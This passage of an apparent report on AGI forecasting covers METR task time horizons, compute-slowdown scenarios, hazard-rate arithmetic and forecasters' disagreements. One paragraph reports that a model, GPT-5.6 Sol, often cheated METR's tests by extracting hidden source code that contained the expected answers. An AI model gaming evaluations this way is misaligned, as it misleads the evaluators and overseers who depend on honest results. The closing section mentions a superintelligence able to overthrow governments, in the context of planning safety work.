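| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR reported the Mythos result as "at least 16 hours" because only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. Many of the human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest.

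Cheating then made the measurements even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the model often exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

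In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. A work week, about 40 hours, is at the top of what one well-informed forecaster expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that her median forecast in January for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40.

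The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about five months. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

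### Do the forecast dates still stand?

The dates are now outdated. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2.3 hours in August 2025. With a doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached a 40-hour work week in early 2028 even without a slowdown, but it reached that length in 2026. If the recent pace continues, it will reach one month at 50% reliability around the middle of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The 2033 date would be right only if the doubling time became about ten times longer almost immediately.

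The 80% forecast has also moved, but it is less certain. Going from Mythos's 3.1 hours to a 167-hour working month takes almost six more doublings. At four months each, the doublings would take until about spring 2028, when the slowdown could start to affect progress.

Compute has not grown fast enough to explain the early arrival. With the values of γ and λ/β given above, compute would have to grow about tenfold a year for the horizon to double every four months. OpenAI's spending has been rising threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Because chips are also getting cheaper, that buys perhaps four to five and a half times as much compute each year. So the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth, which Whitfill and colleagues treated as fixed, must have risen.

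New training methods are one likely reason. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Another is help from AI in research, which Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left out. The gains from new training methods came partly from raising reinforcement learning compute from a very low base, so they may run out just as growth in total compute slows. Help from AI, however, could keep growing and make up for some of the missing compute.

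OpenAI still expects its computing capacity to grow fast in 2027, so spending plans are no reason to expect an earlier slowdown. But the forecast already assumed fast growth until 2028, so we can't tell from these plans whether the later slowdown will happen. If the slowdown came a year later than forecast and cut growth to a third of its earlier rate, as in the example above, every milestone after it would arrive two years sooner.

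The forecast's reasoning has held up better than its dates. A slowdown in 2028 would still delay hard milestones more than easy ones, but the milestones at risk would now be tasks that take several months or a year, or month-long tasks done with very high reliability.

### Checkable tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether they were done successfully. Most real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those from Google's.

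A constant 33-fold gap between the benchmark and internal horizons would amount to only five doublings, or about 20 months at the recent pace. More seriously, Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. This evidence covers only four months, and Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's capability index. Still, it suggests that progress on real work could start to slow while benchmark horizons are still growing exponentially.

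METR found a similar split in November. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to use when success is vague or slow to confirm, and choosing a research direction has both problems.

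### How slow would a slowdown be?

Suppose time horizons double every four months while compute grows fivefold a year. The table shows what happens when compute growth falls to the rates in the earlier spending scenarios. In the middle column, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. In the last column, algorithms keep improving threefold a year regardless of compute growth.

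| Growth in compute | Doubling time if algorithms slow too | Doubling time if algorithms keep their pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2.3× a year (cloud companies keep raising investment) | 8 months | 6 months |
| 1.55× a year (AI speeds up the economy) | 15 months | 7 months |
| 1.4× a year (spending grows with today's economy) | 19 months | 8 months |

Going from a 40-hour task to a 2,000-hour one, about a year of work, takes between five and six doublings. In the bottom row, that means nine years if algorithms slow down with compute and about three and a half if they don't. If new training methods gave a one-time boost and the underlying doubling time is still seven months, the same increase would take about 16 years in the first case and about 6 in the second.

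Much of the disagreement about the length of a plateau is therefore about algorithms. The estimates from Genewein and colleagues fit the last column. They estimate that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, rounding down the product of 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from more investment and 3× from better algorithms. If investment stopped growing but hardware and algorithms kept improving at those rates, the cost of running a given AI workload would still fall at least fourfold a year.

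### Reasons to expect a short plateau

Chips would keep improving even if a developer's annual budget stayed flat, which would prevent a permanent halt, but the wait for each hundredfold increase in compute would be long. It would take about 11 years at the hardware rate that Genewein and colleagues use, and about 15 years at Epoch AI's rate of 1.35× a year.

If larger training runs stopped being worthwhile, a developer could also use more of its existing chips for experiments. In the research formula, doubling experiment compute eventually makes algorithms better by a factor of 2^r, where r is λ/β. That factor is 1.9 with the r estimated for OpenAI and 2.6 with the r of 1.4 from image recognition, which equals roughly 7 to 11 months of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year. The gain is limited because a developer can move the same chips to experiments only once.

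Models already in use would continue to earn money. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Much of the economy still uses little AI, so revenue could keep rising for years after the models stopped improving much.

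If prices fell fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues describe, an AI workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Companies could then afford to use today's best systems on ordinary problems, and research groups could run far more AI researchers. This use would also produce new training data, since models can learn from their own attempts at real tasks.

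However, cheap AI benefits customers more than the companies that have to finance the next generation of models. Genewein and colleagues expect today's cognitive work to become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers, and Todd notes that competition from open models already holds prices down. If the leading company's models stopped improving, its rivals would soon sell equally good ones. Revenue is therefore a strong reason to expect continued demand for chips, but less reason to expect bigger research budgets.

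The missing ingredient might also be an idea, such as a way for models to learn on the job, which was Patel's main example. METR's description of its tasks supports this concern. Its eight-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or freelancer could do in eight hours with no knowledge of the organisation. An experienced employee draws on months of context, which current models mostly lack. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

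If such work needs a new method, someone could still find it under a ceiling on compute. By then, chips would be cheaper and more plentiful, so the method could spread quickly and the jump in capabilities might be large. But the wait would not necessarily be short, because an idea that thousands of well-funded researchers have not found could take another year or twenty.

### Reasons to expect a long one

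Algorithms have improved while compute has grown extraordinarily fast. The history of the Transformer and Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic both suggest that this growth has produced much of what looks like algorithmic progress. If so, algorithmic progress would slow along with compute growth, and the middle column of the table would be closer to the truth.

Developers are also using up easy gains that they can make only once, from reinforcement learning, longer training runs and a larger share of the world's chips. Most of these gains would be gone before a plateau began.

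The scenarios in the table all assume that compute keeps growing, but investors who had paid for AGI and received something less might cut their spending sharply. If a company halved its annual spending on chips, prices would have to fall for 2.3 years before the smaller budget bought as much compute as the old one. After an 80% cut, they would have to fall for more than five years. Some of the best researchers would probably leave too, which Shulman's and Aschenbrenner's accounts of a slowdown did not include.

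A crash of this kind would do less damage if AI revenue already covered the cost of AI research. It would do the most damage if it came early, while companies still depended on borrowed money. The chips would survive, and creditors could sell or rent them cheaply to anyone with a better idea.

How much research AI can do when compute growth slows may matter more than any of this. In the version of the Whitfill model that includes labour, if compute grows only 1.4-fold a year and companies keep hiring as before, time horizons double about every 25 months, compared with nearly 9 months if compute grows fourfold. If AI instead multiplied research labour tenfold every year, the doubling time would be just under 10 months despite the slower compute growth. Cotra thinks AI has already sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, but it would have to do so again each year. If extra researchers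 are of little use without extra experiments, the doubling time would stay close to two years even with that much labour.

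## How should forecasts change when a generation arrives without AGI?

A generation that falls short of AGI should change a forecast only slightly while effective compute is still growing fast. When that growth slows, the chance of AGI in any given year drops sharply, though not to zero. It drops less if AGI depends on an idea no one has had yet, and it can recover quickly if AI speeds up its own development.

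### A worked example

If AGI depends on effective compute, the hazard rate, or the yearly chance of AGI given that it has not arrived yet, is roughly the product of two numbers:

chance per year ≈ orders of magnitude gained per year × chance per order of magnitude

The numbers below are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose AGI needs between 0 and 12 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every amount in that range equally likely. Also suppose that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for six years and by 0.3 a year after that.

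By the start of the sixth year, the last year of fast growth, developers have covered five orders of magnitude without reaching AGI. They cover one of the remaining seven that year, so the chance of reaching AGI that year is 1 in 7, or 14%. In the seventh year, they cover only 0.3 of the remaining six, so the chance is 0.3 in 6, or 5%. The chance per year has fallen by about two thirds, even though the chance per order of magnitude has risen from 1 in 7 to 1 in 6. The median remaining wait is ten years, the time developers need at the slower rate to cover three orders of magnitude, half of the remaining range.

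The yearly chance then rises again as the range narrows, returning to 14% in the fourteenth slow year. This rise depends entirely on the assumption that AGI must arrive within 12 orders of magnitude. For anyone who doubts that assumption, the chance would rise less, or not at all.

Even before growth slows, each year without AGI moves the median date for AGI back by more than a year. The median starts at six years away, then moves to 9.3 years from the start after two years without AGI, and to 16 after six. Each year of fast growth rules out one order of magnitude of compute and moves the midpoint of the remaining range out by half an order of magnitude. That adds 20 months to the median date, because the midpoint falls in the period of slow growth. The AI Futures Project made a similar point when a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecasts. It said it might become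 less confident if the milestone began to look further off, because compute and the research workforce will grow more slowly later, spreading the uncertainty over more years.

A single generation is weak evidence either way. In the example, the first hundredfold step in effective compute has a 1 in 6 chance of reaching AGI, and the next has a 1 in 5 chance if the first does not. A miss is the likely outcome each time, even for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within six years.

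### What changes the result

The table shows how the yearly chance changes under other assumptions, which are just as illustrative.

| Assumption | Year 3 | Year 6 (last fast year) | Year 7 (first slow year) | Median wait from the start of year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All amounts from 0 to 12 are equally likely | 10% | 14% | 5% | 10 years |
| Half of the probability is in the first three orders of magnitude | 25% | 14% | 5% | 10 years |
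| AGI needs an idea that has a 7% chance of turning up each year | 7% | 7% | 7% | just under 10 years |
| Even odds at the start between the first and third rows | 8% | 10% | 6% | about 10 years |
| AI makes the slow growth rate rise by 30% each year | 10% | 14% | 5% | about 5 years |

Someone who thinks AGI is probably close to the present frontier should change their forecast the most after a disappointing model. In the second row, the yearly chance drops from 25% in year 3 to 11% in year 4, even though compute keeps growing at the same rate, because AGI did not appear in the range of compute this person thought most likely to produce it. By year 6 this person has the same forecast as someone who started with the even spread.

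If AGI needs an unknown idea that arrives at a constant rate, slower compute growth doesn't change the yearly chance of AGI, and there is no "decade or bust". But few people can be sure whether AGI needs such an idea or only more compute. Someone who starts with even odds would put 56% on the missing idea after six years without AGI, because the chance of AGI arriving by then was a half if it needed only compute and about a third if it needed the idea. The slowdown would then cut their yearly chance of AGI by about 40%, compared with two thirds if they were sure that AGI needed only compute.

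In the last row, growth starts at 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and AI then raises it. The yearly chance is just as low in the first slow year as in the basic example, but it is back to 14% by the fourth. A miss is most misleading in this case, because the first year or two of a slowdown would look the same whether or not a recovery was coming.

Real forecasts can have the same shape. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead gave it a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, because the model's 70% and nearly 90% seemed too confident. Halstead's numbers imply a chance of about 24% a year until January 2030 and, if the milestone hasn't arrived by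 then, 13% a year for the next five years. The yearly chance falls substantially after a miss, but there is still an even chance that the milestone arrives within those five years.

### What counts as a miss?

Whether a generation has missed AGI depends on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Even when the definition stays the same, the wording of a question can move the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

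The hundredfold argument needs at least two targets: AGI, and AI that can take over AI research, which would be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call the second a Superhuman AI Researcher. It exists when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a stricter standard than this report's definition of AGI.

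The order matters because AI abilities arrive unevenly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes GPT-6 as a system that can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor. Such a system falls short of AGI, but it could still be close to the threshold for an intelligence explosion if AI research is more like mathematics than video editing.

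Patel thinks it is, because AI researchers can measure whether a change has worked. They can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure, and collecting data that a model can't exploit, is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied with a study of pretraining between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs. The gains came mainly from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This is a reasonable answer for pretraining, but it is less convincing for skills such as editing a video to one person's taste, where feedback is slow and there is no dataset to filter.

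The main point of disagreement in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the gap between the research threshold and AGI. Automated researchers might still have to wait for data from fields outside AI, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled has no bearing on how long that would take. A generation could therefore pass the research threshold and greatly speed up AI research without quickly leading to AGI.

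Mowshowitz lists more events to forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A model that falls short of AGI may still bring about some of these, so a forecaster should specify which event a forecast was about before counting it as a miss.

### The misses of 2025

GPT-4.5, which disappointed many users, and GPT-5 are the best test so far of how people react to a generation without AGI.

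Since 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had given 2027 as the median year for AGI. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo moved the median to 2028 in February 2025, the month GPT-4.5 came out. The main reason was two other forecasters' argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, but Kokotajlo suspected that the "pretraining slowdown" had made it more persuasive. By August, when GPT-5 came out, the median was the end of 2029. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a further revision that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

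GPT-5 disappointed partly because people compared it with models only a few months older, over which it was a modest improvement. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* instead compares it with the original GPT-4, which was bad at mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5 could answer known scientific questions better than PhD students in the field.

The models released in 2026 then led forecasters to reverse those revisions. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with the results. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 40%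 by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something as hard as a Millennium Prize problem by about 2054, but OpenAI's system solved one in September 2026.

After a surprise, every forecaster has to decide whether the new trend will last, and Todd traces the error to this decision. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. However, Todd's forecast that AI companies' annualised revenue would be $225 billion at the end of 2026 may prove too high, and the effects on employment and economic output were as small as most people had predicted.

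Those who saw 2025 as a "miss" were right that AGI had not arrived, and it still had not by December 2026, but they were wrong about the pace of progress. Forecasters who lengthened their timelines treated one weak result from pretraining as evidence about progress in general. A better test would have compared capability with the existing trend, regardless of how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning had each contributed.

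### Where forecasters disagree

The largest recent disagreement is about a software intelligence explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that such an explosion will, before 2029, produce AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of the explosion above 50%. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) had already put the chance that AI will do AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

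These forecasts concern different events, so the dates are only loosely comparable.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Main premise at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | March 2025 | A significant chance of AGI by 2030, and otherwise probably a slowdown | How many steps are affordable (3) |
| Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 of AI that learns on the job like a person | Affordable steps (3) and self-improvement (4) |
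| Clark | May 2026 | 60% or more for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | Self-improvement (4) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 | Self-improvement (4) |
| Patel | November 13, 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Self-improvement (4) |
| Mowshowitz | November 18, 2026 | Somewhat under 50% for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Self-improvement (4) |
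| Tadepalli | November 22, 2026 | Superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely | Self-improvement (4), and the step from AI research to other fields |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | November 27, 2026 | About 20% for an explosion before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | Self-improvement on fixed compute (4) |

In 2025 the argument was mostly about Premise 3, that only a few more large steps are affordable. Todd thought that investment and the research workforce could not keep growing at their current rates much beyond 2030, so either AGI or a marked slowdown would probably come by then. But someone can accept that limit, place most of the probability of AGI before 2030, and still doubt that AGI will be missing in 2040, because another ten years of better chips and algorithms might be enough. In the worked example, there is a 25% chance that AGI has not arrived after six fast years and ten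 slow ones.

In the June 2025 essay, Patel thought the world could look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s if AGI arrived late. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid progress. An *AI 2027* writer replied beneath the essay that they disagreed only about learning on the job, which the writer expected AI to manage by the end of 2028. The writer argued that once AI could code better than people, research would speed up so much that an idea due in 2032 would arrive within the year. Patel now accepts much the same argument, and this change of mind has little to do with how many steps are affordable.

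Progress in mathematics influenced Patel most. Patel says models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Ord has pointed out that there is still very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, where a company wants to know whether a method makes training more efficient and does not much care about the theory. The comparison's weak point is that checking a proof takes little compute, while testing a new training method may need a large experiment. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence about AI's research skill than about the compute bottleneck.

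Patel now expects something like "GPT-7 or GPT-8" to lead within a year to AI as generally capable as people. In the 2024 argument, GPT-7 was the last model anyone could afford.

Erdil still doubts that the feedback on a fixed pool of compute and data would last for many orders of magnitude. His two numbers refer to different events, but together they imply a chance of roughly 10% a year until 2029 and 4% a year from then until 2040. His view has become less conservative. A 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. One argument in it was that smart AI is like horsepower, which transformed the economy during the Industrial Revolution only alongside changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

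The AI Futures Project's latest forecast depends heavily on one piece of evidence. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

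The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company over the same few months. Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the usual formula implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure underestimates the total effect of AI, since GPT-5.2 was already a useful research tool, but it makes the much larger speed-ups reported by Anthropic's staff harder to believe.

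Others expect a longer wait because they think the missing ingredient is ideas. In the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that evolution found many algorithmic ideas for building minds through a vast search, and that people have found few of them. He considers models' successes so far poor evidence that the rest are close. Abram, who gave about a 50% chance of unbounded self-improvement by 2029, replied that AI developers can fail and try again as often as they like. He also counted two large changes of method in four years, training for conversation in 2022 and reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024. If such ideas arrive every two years and AGI needs three more, the average wait is six years. But nobody knows how many ideas AGI needs, and AI that is good at research would find them sooner, so this disagreement also depends on Premise 4.

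### Planning safety work

A falling hazard rate gives people working on AI safety a reason to prepare for early arrival first. If AGI or automated AI research comes in 2027 or 2028, only work already under way can help. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Lifland and colleagues, who say companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

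Slower projects still have a good chance of being useful. In the worked example, an eight-year research programme has a 45% chance of finishing before AGI. Tsvi thinks that people trying to reduce existential risk already put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. He could be right even if AGI will probably arrive before 2030, because a project's value also depends on how many other people are doing similar work and how much it would achieve in the time available.

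Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than would be left if AGI arrived in 2027, or if it has no fallback for 2027 passing without AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which observations would change a plan. Their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind a long timeline. By late 2026 the best models could finish tasks of about a week, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, so both triggers were close enough to need frequent checking.

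A miss would give safety researchers more time, but the danger would remain. In the example, AGI still has a 50% chance of arriving in the first slow decade. Developers would still have their chips and their best models, and a new idea could end the slow period with little warning. The extra years would reduce the risk only if people used them to learn how to align and control more capable systems, and a run of disappointing models could make that work harder to fund.
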